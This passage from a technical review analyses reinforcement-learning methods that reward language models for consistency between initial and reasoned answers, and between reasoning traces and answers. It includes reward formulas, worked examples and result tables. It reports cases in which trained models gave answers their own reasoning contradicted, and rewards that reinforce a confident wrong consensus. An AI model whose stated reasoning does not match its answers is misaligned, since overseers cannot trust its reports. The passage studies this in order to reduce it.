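| Qwen2.5-72B, score only | 68.5% | 82.3% | 65.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT | 70.3% | 79.4% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| With GRPO | 72.8% | 82.1% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| With GRPO and token weights | 73.1% | 81.9% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| With mode balancing as well | 73.1% | 82.4% | 66.5% | 73.4% |

GRPO raised accuracy on ordinary queries by 2.4 points, and almost all of the gain seems to come from the boundary between scores of 1 and 2. After SFT, the model correctly scored only 46% of the pages that deserved a 1. After GRPO, this rose to 65%, but the model got worse at scoring pages that deserved a 2. The per-score results work out to about 880 more correct answers on the 1s and 550 fewer on the 2s. The SFT model had probably been scoring weak pages too high, and reinforcement learning corrected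 this. More SFT might have done the same, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Mode balancing barely changed accuracy but improved the ordering of results, by 0.5 points on ordinary queries and 1.6 on rare ones. It is meant to prevent a problem visible in the training charts, where GRPO's ordering got sharply worse after about 20,000 examples. The problem looks milder in the table. By the end of training, GRPO alone still ordered results better than SFT on ordinary queries, though slightly worse on rare ones.

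Zhang and colleagues then trained the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to imitate the 32B model. It was 70.9% accurate on ordinary queries, compared with 73.1% for the 32B model. A small model trained only on the 72B model's scores reached 68.5%, the same as the 72B model. Zhang and colleagues credit the reasoning traces for the difference between the two small models. But the 32B model was also 4.6 points more accurate than the 72B model, which could explain the difference by itself.

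### A content filter that can explain before or after

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, built a content filter that sorts text into 28 risk categories, such as dangerous weapons, or marks it as safe. The filter outputs the category as its first token. An operator can block the text if that token's probability passes a chosen threshold, and request the explanation only when a moderator needs it.

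During SFT, the model learned to write the category and then the explanation. Lin and colleagues argue that this order guides the model towards categories it can justify. The loss supports this only indirectly, because it trains the model to explain the category in the example, not the one it would have chosen.

SFT worked well all the same. In one test, the prompt supplied new rules for an online shop. The filter scored 0.91 without reasoning, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B model scored 0.49 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right.)

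Lin and colleagues then added GRPO to a version of the filter that had learned from 2 million examples. A response earned 0.5 for correctly deciding whether the text was safe and 0.5 for the right category, and lost 0.2 for a format error. They tested the filter in direct mode and with the explanation first. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Direct, SFT | Direct, SFT and GRPO | Explanation first, SFT | Explanation first, SFT and GRPO |
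|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.54 | 79.75 | 78.39 | 79.84 |
| Responses | 80.63 | 80.58 | 78.34 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 76.46 | 74.19 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 | 78.21 | 76.42 | 78.55 |
| Attack prompts | 93.66 | 93.79 | 92.47 | 94.09 |
| Responses to attacks | 83.79 | 83.86 | 82.10 | 83.55 |
| Safe-completion prompts | 89.32 | 89.91 | 88.58 | 90.53 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.87 | 54.93 | 53.17 | 54.76 |

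(Attack prompts try to get round a model's safeguards. The safe-completion tests check that the filter lets constructive replies through.)

GRPO raised the filter's average score by 2.2 points when the explanation came first, but by only 0.4 in direct mode, where two of the eight scores fell. Before GRPO, explaining first lowered the filter's score on every test. After GRPO, explaining first raised the score on six of the eight tests, but by more than 1 point only on multilingual prompts.

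Part of the larger gain may come from practice, since SFT had taught the filter to classify first and explaining first was new to it. Lin and colleagues don't state which order the responses had during GRPO. If the explanation came first, the reward could affect the direct answers only through the shared parameters.

The released filter was trained with SFT alone, because the small gains in direct mode didn't justify the extra complexity. As in the search experiment, a much smaller model could learn most of the skill. A 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 82.5 on ordinary prompts, compared with 82.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

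### Reversing the order of a reasoning model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained R-Log, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to analyse logs, the records that software writes as it runs. They used SFT on about 2,600 examples with reasoning, followed by GRPO. R-Log reasons before it answers. For a second version, R-Log-fast, they put the answer before the reasoning in the training data, so that generation could stop as soon as the model had answered.

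R-Log-fast was nearly five times as fast as R-Log and kept 93% of its performance on average. The loss was relatively large on log interpretation, where the model explains an entry in plain language and can easily miss a small detail. In one example, existing models misread a response time of 1 millisecond as "a minute", while R-Log read it correctly after reasoning. The other four tasks were separating a log's fixed text from its variable parts, detecting anomalies, finding root causes and recommending solutions.

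Three of the five tasks are scored by how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so the 93% is not an accuracy. The model's answers to those tasks are also longer than one token, so it can work out part of an answer while writing it. Liu and colleagues don't report a version of R-Log-fast without GRPO, so its results can't show how much reinforcement learning improved the early answers. The reward scored only the answer and the format, so the quality of the reasoning after the answer did not affect the reward.

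### When reinforcement learning improves the first answer

Wu and colleagues tested whether training the reasoned answer also improves the direct one. They first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B to name the better of two responses in one token. They then used GRPO only on judgments with reasoning, which the model entered when the prompt ended with the extra word "tie". The accuracies on three tests were:

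| Test | Direct, before GRPO | Direct, after GRPO | Reasoned, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.8% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| RM-Bench | 80.1% | 80.2% | 88.2% |
| JudgeBench | 64.4% | 65.1% | 72.4% |

The accuracy of the direct answers hardly changed after GRPO. Wu and colleagues present this as good news because learning to give reasoned answers didn't damage the model's ability to answer directly, but it also means that the direct answers gained almost nothing from the training. The researchers don't give the accuracy of reasoned answers before GRPO, so it's unclear how much there was to gain. SFT on direct answers did help the reasoned answers, which were 1.7 to 4.8 points more accurate when this step came before GRPO than when it was skipped.

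Their results also allow an estimate of agreement, because two wrong answers to a two-option question must be the same. On JudgeBench, both answers were right on 46.4% of questions and both wrong on 9.7%, so they agreed on about 56%. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree about as often, so sharing parameters evidently isn't enough to make a model's two answers agree.

Reinforcement learning seems most likely to improve an initial answer if the reward scores that answer directly and the model already gets it right some of the time, but not reliably. The search model met both conditions on the pages that deserved a 1. The content filter had less to gain, because GRPO reused the same labelled data as SFT. If the model reasons first, GRPO can also reinforce better reasoning, and most of the benefit then goes to the reasoned answer. Liu and colleagues found that R-Log, which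 reasons before it answers, did better on all five tasks than a model trained only with SFT on a matched number of tokens. None of the studies made this comparison for initial answers, so the size of GRPO's advantage there is uncertain.

A developer who wants better reasoning to improve the initial answer therefore has to add a training step, such as SFT on the model's own reasoned answers or RL that rewards initial answers for matching them.

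## Rewarding the early answer for matching the reasoned one

A model's reasoned answers are usually more accurate than its initial answers, so they can be used in place of a missing answer key. Jia and colleagues based their method, PaceReasoner, on this idea.

In PaceReasoner, the model writes 15 responses to each training question and decides in each one whether to reason. A long response contains a reasoning trace and then an answer. A short response leaves the reasoning block empty and goes straight to the answer, so it usually gives an initial answer. GRPO then compares all 15 responses in one group and updates the model on them, including its choice of mode. Each response earns

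reward = format + answer + behaviour

The format term is 1 for a response in either valid format and 0 otherwise. The other two terms depend on agreement.

### Two consensus labels

The answer term uses two consensus labels. The long label is the most common answer among the long responses, and the overall label is the most common answer among all the responses. The long label draws on better answers, but some questions may have few long responses. The overall label always has more votes behind it, but inaccurate short answers can dominate it. PaceReasoner mixes the two:

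answer = (1 − w) × [1 if the response matches the overall label] + w × [1 if it matches the long label]

w = s × (v₁ − v₂) / N

Here, s is the fraction of training completed, N is the number of long responses, and v₁ and v₂ are the vote counts of the two most common long answers. If N is below a set minimum, w is 0 and only the overall label matters. Jia and colleagues call the fraction (v₁ − v₂)/N a confidence weight, but it measures only how strongly the long responses agree, so it is 1 even if they all give the same wrong answer.

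Suppose training is 90% complete and a question has eight responses, including enough long ones to meet the minimum. The long answers are 12, 12 and 15, and the short answers are 15, 15, 15, 15 and 12. The long label is 12, by two votes to one, so w = 0.9 × (2 − 1)/3 = 0.3. The overall label is 15, by five votes to three. A response that answers 15 therefore earns 0.7, and one that answers 12 earns 0.3.

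Even this late in training, the answer that most short responses gave still gets the higher reward, including among the long responses. The long response that answered 15 gets a higher reward than the two that answered 12, so this term pulls the model's reasoned answers towards its initial ones, which is the reverse of what the method is meant to do.

When the labels conflict, the long label wins only if w is above 0.5. This can't happen in the first half of training, because s is below 0.5. In the example, the long label would win only if all three long responses agreed.

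### The bonus for short answers

With only the format and answer terms, the model would tend to stop giving short answers, because its long answers match the labels more often. PaceReasoner therefore pays a bonus for each valid short response:

bonus = 2 × [(1 − s) + s × (1 if it matches the long label)]

At the start of training, every short response gets 2 points. By the end, only short responses that match the long label get 2 points. In the example, a short answer of 12 gets 2 points and a short answer of 15 gets 0.2.

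A bonus this large could make the model stop reasoning, which would leave no long answers to learn from. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues use the behaviour term, which is the bonus multiplied by cos(πρ), where ρ is the share of short responses in the whole batch of questions. The cosine is 1 when no responses are short, 0 when half are, and −1 when all are.

This control has a side effect that follows from the equations, though Jia and colleagues don't report it. Once more than half the batch is short, the bonus becomes a penalty, and the penalty is largest for the short answers that agree with the long label. These are the total rewards in the example, including the format point:

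| Response | 37.5% of batch short | 50% short | 62.5% short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, answers 12 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Long, answers 15 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Short, answers 12 | 2.07 | 1.30 | 0.53 |
| Short, answers 15 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.62 |

The short response that agrees with the long label gets the highest reward when 37.5% of the responses in the batch are short, and the lowest when 62.5% are. The short responses that answer 12 and 15 get the same reward when about 43% of the batch is short.

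The penalty can outweigh the answer term even when both labels are the same. At the end of training, a short response earns 2 + 2cos(πρ) if it matches both labels and 1 if it matches neither, so the matching response earns less once more than two thirds of the batch is short. A flat penalty on all short responses would limit their number without penalizing agreement. The training curves show that the model kept using both modes, but the cosine doesn't hold the share of short responses at one half, so it's unclear how often this side effect mattered.

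### How far PaceReasoner closed the gap

Jia and colleagues trained three models separately on four sets of questions. Their main baseline was TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which rewards a response for matching the majority of all the responses. The table gives accuracies for one of the three models, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training and mode | CSQA | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
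|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, short | 78.1% | 22.9% | 19.4% | 22.9% | 35.8% |
| PaceReasoner, short | 80.2% | 36.9% | 39.8% | 39.1% | 49.0% |
| TTRL, long | 80.9% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 93.1% | 71.3% |
| PaceReasoner, long | 80.8% | 36.9% | 77.2% | 93.7% | 72.2% |

PaceReasoner's short answers were 13.2 points more accurate on average than TTRL's, and its long answers were slightly more accurate too. The gap between the two modes narrowed because the short answers improved more.

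On CSQA, the set of commonsense questions, the gap almost disappeared, but TTRL had already reduced it to 2.8 points. On GSM8K, it was still 54.6 points, so the long and short answers could agree on at most 45.4% of the problems. Jia and colleagues don't report agreement itself, and even on CSQA we can infer from the two accuracies only that agreement was at least 61%.

The gaps in maths may be wide because an immediate answer can fit only a limited number of steps. The released Qwen3-4B, which has had ordinary post-training, scored only 18.4% on GSM8K in Jia and colleagues' test with thinking off. It scored 86.1% in Kalwar and colleagues' test, where it could probably show some working in its answer.

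PaceReasoner also outperformed TTRL on the other two models. With Qwen3-8B-Base, its average short accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 37.0% for TTRL, and on GSM8K the scores were 46.0% and 8.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PaceReasoner scored 31.1% and TTRL 23.7%. But CRISP, which trains a model on its own concise reasoning, scored 29.9% on the Llama model, so PaceReasoner's lead over the best alternative was only 1.2 points.

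### Training on the test questions

PaceReasoner trains the model on the same questions later used to test it. The training doesn't use the correct answers, but it goes through the questions 15 times, so the model could memorise its own consensus answer to each one. A higher score would then be only weak evidence that the model does better on new questions.

Jia and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on one set of questions and testing it on another:

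| Test | Training questions | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | None | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | CSQA | 34.7% | 37.4% |
| MATH-500 | None | 31.6% | 50.0% |
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 77.2% |
| MATH-500 | GSM8K | 36.8% | 74.2% |

Training on questions different from the test questions kept 91% of the gain in short accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 63% on MATH-500, so memorisation can't explain most of the improvement. However, the training and test questions were still of the same type, multiple choice for GPQA Diamond and maths for MATH-500.

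The GPQA result is also less impressive than it looks. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the untrained model's 11.6% suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. Much of what it learned may have been the required answer format. The released Qwen3-4B scored 37.8% on the same test with thinking off, slightly above PaceReasoner. After PaceReasoner training on GPQA, short responses averaged 51 tokens before the answer, compared with 12 on CSQA, so some probably included a little reasoning.

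On MATH-500, by contrast, the real improvement in initial answers could be larger than the measured 8 points. The untrained model wrote about 400 tokens before its answer even when told to answer briefly, so its 31.6% score doesn't measure its accuracy without reasoning.

### Which parts of the reward helped

To test whether rewarding agreement mattered, Jia and colleagues kept the cosine but gave every valid short response the same bonus, whether or not it matched the long label. Short accuracy fell from 39.1% to 25.8% on GSM8K and from 36.9% to 33.3% on GPQA Diamond, and hardly changed on the other two tests. Rewarding agreement therefore seems to have helped a lot on GSM8K, perhaps a little on GPQA Diamond, and not noticeably on the others.

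Mixing the labels helped on most tests. With only the overall label in the answer term, the model scored 26.1% on GSM8K. With only the long label, it scored 36.9% on GSM8K. It also scored 45.0% on MATH-500, higher than the full method's 39.8%. Jia and colleagues did not test the confidence weight separately, so its contribution is unknown.

Removing the cosine did the most damage. Short responses came to dominate the samples, and their accuracy fell to 16.8% on GSM8K and to zero on GPQA Diamond. Halving the bonus made the model stop giving short responses on the two maths sets. The method evidently needs careful tuning. Jia and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between training runs, and they warn that a confident but wrong consensus can reinforce itself.

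### Rewarding a trace for pointing steadily to its answer

PaceReasoner compares the final answers of separate responses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces CoVo, which instead checks each reasoning trace for early signs of an answer. This is a different group from the one that trained the search-ranking model.

The model first writes several responses to a question, and the software collects all the different final answers. It then splits each trace into T steps, for instance at line breaks. Before each step, it measures how far the model is from each candidate answer y:

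distance = −(1/|y|) × Σ log p(next token of y | question, trace so far, earlier tokens of y)

A candidate's distance is short when the model assigns it a high probability at that point. This resembles cutting the trace and forcing an answer, except that the software compares the probabilities of known candidates instead of having the model write an answer. The first measurement comes before any reasoning, so the nearest candidate there is roughly the model's initial answer.

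Two scores summarise the trace. Consistency, C, is the share of the T measurements at which the trace's final answer is the nearest candidate. Volatility, V, is the position, counted from 0, of the last measurement at which another candidate is nearer, divided by T.

For example, suppose the responses to the apples question end in either 9 or 27. A five-step trace ends in 9, and the nearest candidates at its steps are 27, 9, 27, 9 and 9. Its consistency is 3/5 = 0.6. The last departure from 9 is at position 2, counting from 0, so its volatility is 2/5 = 0.4. If 27 had been nearest only at the first step, consistency would be 0.8 and volatility 0.

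CoVo gives the same reward to all G traces that end in the same answer. It turns each trace into an arrow of length C at an angle of V radians, and the reward is the length of the average arrow:

reward = (1/G) × √[ (Σ C cos V)² + (Σ C sin V)² ]

Since this is an average, popular answers have no automatic advantage. Suppose six traces end in 27 with a consistency of 0.5, and two end in 9 with a consistency of 0.9. If volatility is the same throughout, each trace ending in 9 earns 0.9 and each trace ending in 27 earns 0.5, whereas a majority vote would have rewarded 27.

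Under the printed formula, volatility has a limited effect on the reward. If all the traces for an answer are equally volatile, their arrows point the same way, and the reward is their average consistency, however high the volatility is. Differences in volatility can shorten the average arrow by at most about 12%, because the angles span less than one radian. Zhang and colleagues state that the reward, like the simpler C − V, falls as volatility rises, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

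A second term rewards steps to which the model assigned low probability, to keep the responses varied. CoVo updates the model with Reinforce++, which is related to GRPO and also uses clipping and normalised advantages.

The case for the method rests on a pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in maths and general-knowledge questions. Correct traces moved towards their final answers early and stayed there, while wrong traces kept changing direction for longer. Differences in difficulty may explain part of this pattern, because a model tends to settle early and answer correctly on easy questions. Zhang and colleagues compared traces with the same number of steps, but not traces from the same question.

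The accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were:

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Olympiad Bench | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 85.9% | 27.9% | 41.7% | 29.7% | 73.6% |
| GRPO with known answers | 67.4% | 88.7% | 29.4% | 43.2% | 31.3% | 75.5% |
| TTRL | 67.8% | 88.6% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 31.3% | 75.5% |
| CoVo | 68.2% | 88.7% | 29.6% | 43.5% | 31.7% | 75.7% |

CoVo and TTRL both did about as well as training with an answer key. CoVo never led TTRL by more than 0.4 points on these tests, which is two problems on MATH-500. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training without labels than for using the contents of the reasoning trace.

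It also doesn't show whether CoVo improves initial answers, because Zhang and colleagues tested only reasoned ones. The reward favours a match between the initial and reasoned answers, but only one of its T measurements is taken before any reasoning. A trace that points to its final answer from the beginning gets the highest reward, and a model that commits to an answer early would produce the same pattern. Some other rewards penalise early certainty for that reason.

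### An agreement bonus that did nothing

PaceReasoner and CoVo work without an answer key. A developer who has one might reward correct answers and add a small bonus for agreement. Jiang and Zhai (2026) tried this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that the bonus had no effect on training.

They studied agreement between different wordings of one question. A problem lists facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether one person is in front of another. A second wording might say that Bob is behind Amy, which doesn't change the answer. For each problem, Qwen3.5-9B answered four wordings four times each, with only a yes or a no. An answer earned

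reward = (1 if correct) + ½ × max(0, a − [q² + (1 − q)²])

Here a is the share of answers to the other three wordings that match this one, and q is the share of all 16 answers that are "yes". The expression in square brackets is the probability that two random answers would match if each were "yes" with probability q.

GRPO calculated the advantages separately for each wording, which made the bonus useless. All four answers to one wording share the same q and are compared with the same set of answers, so within that group the reward depends only on whether an answer is "yes" or "no".

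Call the higher reward h and the lower one l, and let p be the share of answers that earn h. Then:

mean = l + p(h − l)

h − mean = (1 − p)(h − l)

l − mean = −p(h − l)

standard deviation = (h − l) × √(p(1 − p))

Dividing each difference by the standard deviation cancels h − l and leaves advantages of √((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves this result for rewards of 0 and 1, and the same steps work for any two values. The advantages depend only on the share p, so a bonus that widens or narrows the gap between the two rewards doesn't change them.

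Suppose the four answers to one wording are yes, yes, yes and no, and "yes" is correct. Nine of the 12 answers to the other wordings are also "yes". Then q is 0.75, chance agreement is 0.625, and a "yes" has an agreement of 0.75 and gets a bonus of ½ × 0.125 = 0.0625. The rewards are therefore 1.0625, 1.0625, 1.0625 and 0. The advantages are 0.58 for each "yes" and −1.73 for the "no", the same as for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

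Jiang and Zhai's bonus can't make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one, because the bonus is at most 0.25 and a correct answer earns a full point. A large enough bonus could do so and change the result. Jiang and Zhai confirmed the cancellation in their training logs, where the advantages with and without the bonus pointed in the same direction at every step that updated the model.

The model still became more consistent. On 12 kinds of relation that it had not seen in training, it gave the same answer to both wordings in 83.5% of question pairs, up from 60.0%. The analysis of the advantages showed that the bonus had no effect, so this gain came entirely from the reward for correct answers.

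### When this applies to initial and refined answers

Whether the same cancellation affects initial and refined answers depends on which responses GRPO compares.

Suppose a developer puts only direct-mode answers in a group. Each answer earns 1 point for being correct and another 0.5 for matching the consensus of the model's reasoned answers. If the consensus is correct, every right answer earns 1.5 and every wrong answer earns 0, and because there are only these two values, the bonus cancels.

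If the consensus is wrong, there can be three values. Let the direct answers to the apples question be 9, 27, 27 and 3, and let the reasoned consensus be 27:

| Direct answer | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 27 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 27 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |

This time the bonus affects training, but it keeps the update from making the wrong answer, 27, less likely. With an answer key and separate groups, such a bonus therefore doesn't help when the consensus is right and can do harm when it is wrong.

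The outcome is different if each response contains both an initial and a refined answer. Suppose a response earns 1 point if its refined answer is correct and a bonus of λ if the two answers match. The possible rewards are 1 + λ, 1, λ and 0, so the bonus usually does not cancel out in a group that contains several of these values.

The bonus can also become much stronger than the developer intended. If all the refined answers in a group are correct, the rewards can only be 1 + λ or 1. When half the responses have an initial answer that matches the refined one, the advantages are 1 and −1, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01. Normalisation removes the size of the bonus, and since the bonus is the only difference between the responses, it determines the whole update. The same happens when all the refined answers are wrong, and the update then favours responses that gave the same wrong answer twice.

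*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this effect for groups in which every response matches the majority answer. In mixed groups, the size of the extra reward generally still matters. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds the same amplification in AI agents when every attempt in a group fails.

### Ways to keep the bonus at its intended size

One remedy is to subtract the group's mean but not divide by its standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this preserves the scale of a reward, as does scaling after the division. *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved results when the rewards were noisy scores from another model, but made little difference in maths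 with rewards of 0 and 1.

This prevents amplification, because a small bonus stays small. It helps less with a bonus that cancels. When a group has only two rewards, a wider gap between them gives the question more weight, but the update still favours the same answer. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, even the extra weight would have disappeared, because the training software cut every update above a fixed size down to that size, and all the updates that changed the model were above it.

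Jiang and Zhai instead put all 16 answers to a problem in one group and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The answers could then earn more than two different rewards. The bonus changed the direction of the updates by only about 3 degrees, since the majority answer was nearly always correct. In two training runs, it raised agreement between wordings by 1.8 and 0.2 points. Changing only the random seed changed agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the bonus had no clear benefit.

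Subtracting the mean can also remove an agreement bonus by itself. If a group has two responses and both earn the bonus when they match, the bonus raises both rewards and their mean by the same amount, so it vanishes. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a more general result for bonuses that depend equally on both members of a pair. In a group of K independent responses to the same prompt, GRPO's average update gives such a bonus only this fraction of its proper weight:

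(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The fraction is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half. A developer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four, but no multiplier works in groups of two. Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. In their experiments, they reward responses for differing rather than agreeing, but the proof covers both.

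Another option is to make agreement the main reward. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, trained models on questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. If the software mirrors the image, the answer should change from true to false or the reverse. Two answers earn a point if they have the right relationship, and no correctness reward is present to drown it out. (The responses also earn a point for the right format.)

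The model answers each version eight times, and Uscidda and colleagues pair the answers across versions so that as few pairs as possible are consistent. Suppose there were only four answers per version, and the model answered the original question true, true, true and false, and the mirrored one false, false, false and true. Matching opposite answers would make all four pairs consistent. The strictest pairing matches the mirrored question's one "true" with a "true" from the original, and the original's one "false" with a "false" from the mirrored question, which leaves only two consistent pairs. The model can earn full marks only if its answers are consistent however they are paired.

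For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, this raised average accuracy on four spatial tasks from 63.4% to 76.8%. Random pairing reached 74.7%, and training with known answers reached 79.6%. Uscidda and colleagues did not try the strict pairing between direct-mode and reasoned answers, but it would work just as well there. A model that always answered "true" would fail their test whenever the two answers ought to differ, but it would always pass a test that only checked whether its direct-mode and reasoned answers matched.

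## Rewarding reasoning that supports its answer

Most methods that researchers call "consistency-aware" check whether a model's reasoning trace supports its reasoned answer. They don't measure agreement between the initial and reasoned answers, because they never ask the model for an answer without reasoning. Researchers built them because rewarding only the reasoned answer can lead a model to give answers that its trace doesn't support.

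*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with GRPO that was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. In its trace, the model reasoned that the cone looked smaller and was therefore farther away, so the trailer was closer. It then answered "traffic cone", which was correct but contradicted its reasoning.

### How the trace and the answer come apart

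A rule that checks only the answer gives this response full reward, so GRPO reinforces the mistaken trace along with the answer. It also makes the model more likely to answer "traffic cone" after reasoning that supports the trailer. Conversely, if the model correctly reasons that the cone is closer but answers "trailer", the update makes the sound reasoning less likely.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, examined Video-R1's responses to MMVU, a test of expert-level questions about videos. Correct reasoning led to a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, and wrong reasoning led to a right answer in 2.5%. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in the four models they trained. When the trace and the answer pointed to different options, the answer was right more often than the trace. In such cases,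 a model gets more reward by ignoring its trace than by following it.

How often invalid reasoning leads to a right answer depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this rarely happened in maths, because a problem has so many possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, invalid reasoning has a one-in-four chance of reaching the right answer.

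In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that on a multiple-choice Chinese judicial exam, the share of responses whose trace contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31% during GRPO training. (This is a different group from the one that built the content filter.) The problem also appears in tasks without answer options. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw a box around the object a user needs. Of the boxes that GRPO corrected, 15.8% came with a trace about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training.

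A trace can also support its answer with invalid steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the share of correct answers on hard logic problems in plain text from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the reasoning often remained unsound. The methods below don't check for soundness.

### GRPO-CARE: a bonus from a slower copy of the model

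*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch a video filmed from a person's viewpoint and choose the person's next action. After training with plain GRPO, the model's reasoning supported its answer in only 57.9% of responses, as judged by GPT-4.1. In one case, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but the model answered that the person should hit the ball with a club.

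GRPO-CARE keeps a reference model, a copy of the model in training that changes more slowly. Every 10 steps, each of the copy's parameters moves 0.5% of the way towards its value in the current model. After 1,000 steps, the starting model's parameters still have a weight of about 61% in the copy.

The software gives this copy the question, the video and the trace, then computes p, the average probability that the copy assigns to the tokens of the model's answer. It does this only for right answers, and it caps p at 0.95. A right answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if its p is no more than 0.01 below the average for the right answers in the group. Suppose three of four responses are right:

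| Answer | p | p after cap | Reward with bonus | Advantage | Advantage without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Wrong | Not computed | Not computed | 0 | −1.63 | −1.73 |

The average capped p is 0.717, so the threshold is 0.707. The third response has the right answer, but the copy assigns that answer a low probability after reading the trace, so the update no longer reinforces the response.

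If the bonus were not restricted to right answers, a confident argument for a wrong option would also earn it. Sun and colleagues explain that the probability a model assigns to its own answer after a reasoning trace mainly measures whether the answer fits the trace, not whether it is correct.

The design's rules create two weaknesses. If a group contains only one right response, that response's score is also the average it is compared with, so it always gets the bonus, even if its trace supports a different answer. The copy also receives the video, so it may assign the right answer a high probability even without the trace.

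Chen and colleagues compared GRPO-CARE with several variants. The easiest level of their test uses kitchens like those in training, and the hardest uses new tasks in new surroundings.

| Training | Accuracy, easiest level | Accuracy, hardest level | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to p | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
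| Bonus if the copy answers correctly from the trace | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 24.5% in consistency and 6.7% on the hardest level are in percentage points. The relative increases are 42% and 14%.

The bonus accounts for only part of GRPO-CARE's improvement. The method also drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that change alone raised consistency by 12.1 points and accuracy on the hardest level by 4.6. Adding the bonus raised consistency by another 12.4 points and accuracy by another 2.1. Chen and colleagues argue that the drift penalty mostly restricts the reasoning trace, which is much longer than the answer, and so keeps the model from changing how it reasons.

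The most consistent model in the table was not the most accurate. During its training, the copy wrote a new answer from the trace, and the bonus depended on whether that answer was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling an answer.

### ACRE: shuffling the options

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, tests the trace by using it twice. After the model has written a trace and an answer, the software shuffles the options, gives the model the question again with the same trace, and asks for a second answer. The reward depends on both answers (the totals leave out points for format and length):

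| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Correctness reward | ACRE's addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACRE takes only 0.1 points from a right answer that changes after the shuffle, but adds 0.9 to a wrong answer if the same trace leads to the right answer the second time. In groups with both right and wrong first answers, it therefore does more to protect good traces from a bad final step than to discourage right answers with bad traces. When all the first answers are right, however, the 0.1 difference determines the whole update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

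The results on MMVU show that "consistency" can mean quite different things:

| Training | Trace supports answer, judged by GPT-4o-mini | Same answer after shuffle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.3% | 31.4% | 61.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 79.7% | 49.8% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then ACRE | 82.8% | 74.6% | 65.6% |

GRPO lowered the first measure of consistency and raised the second. The SFT model often ended its traces with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". A judge would accept that as support for answer C, but after the shuffle, C stands for a different answer. On VideoMME, the SFT model kept its answer only 12.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, evidently because it was following the letter.

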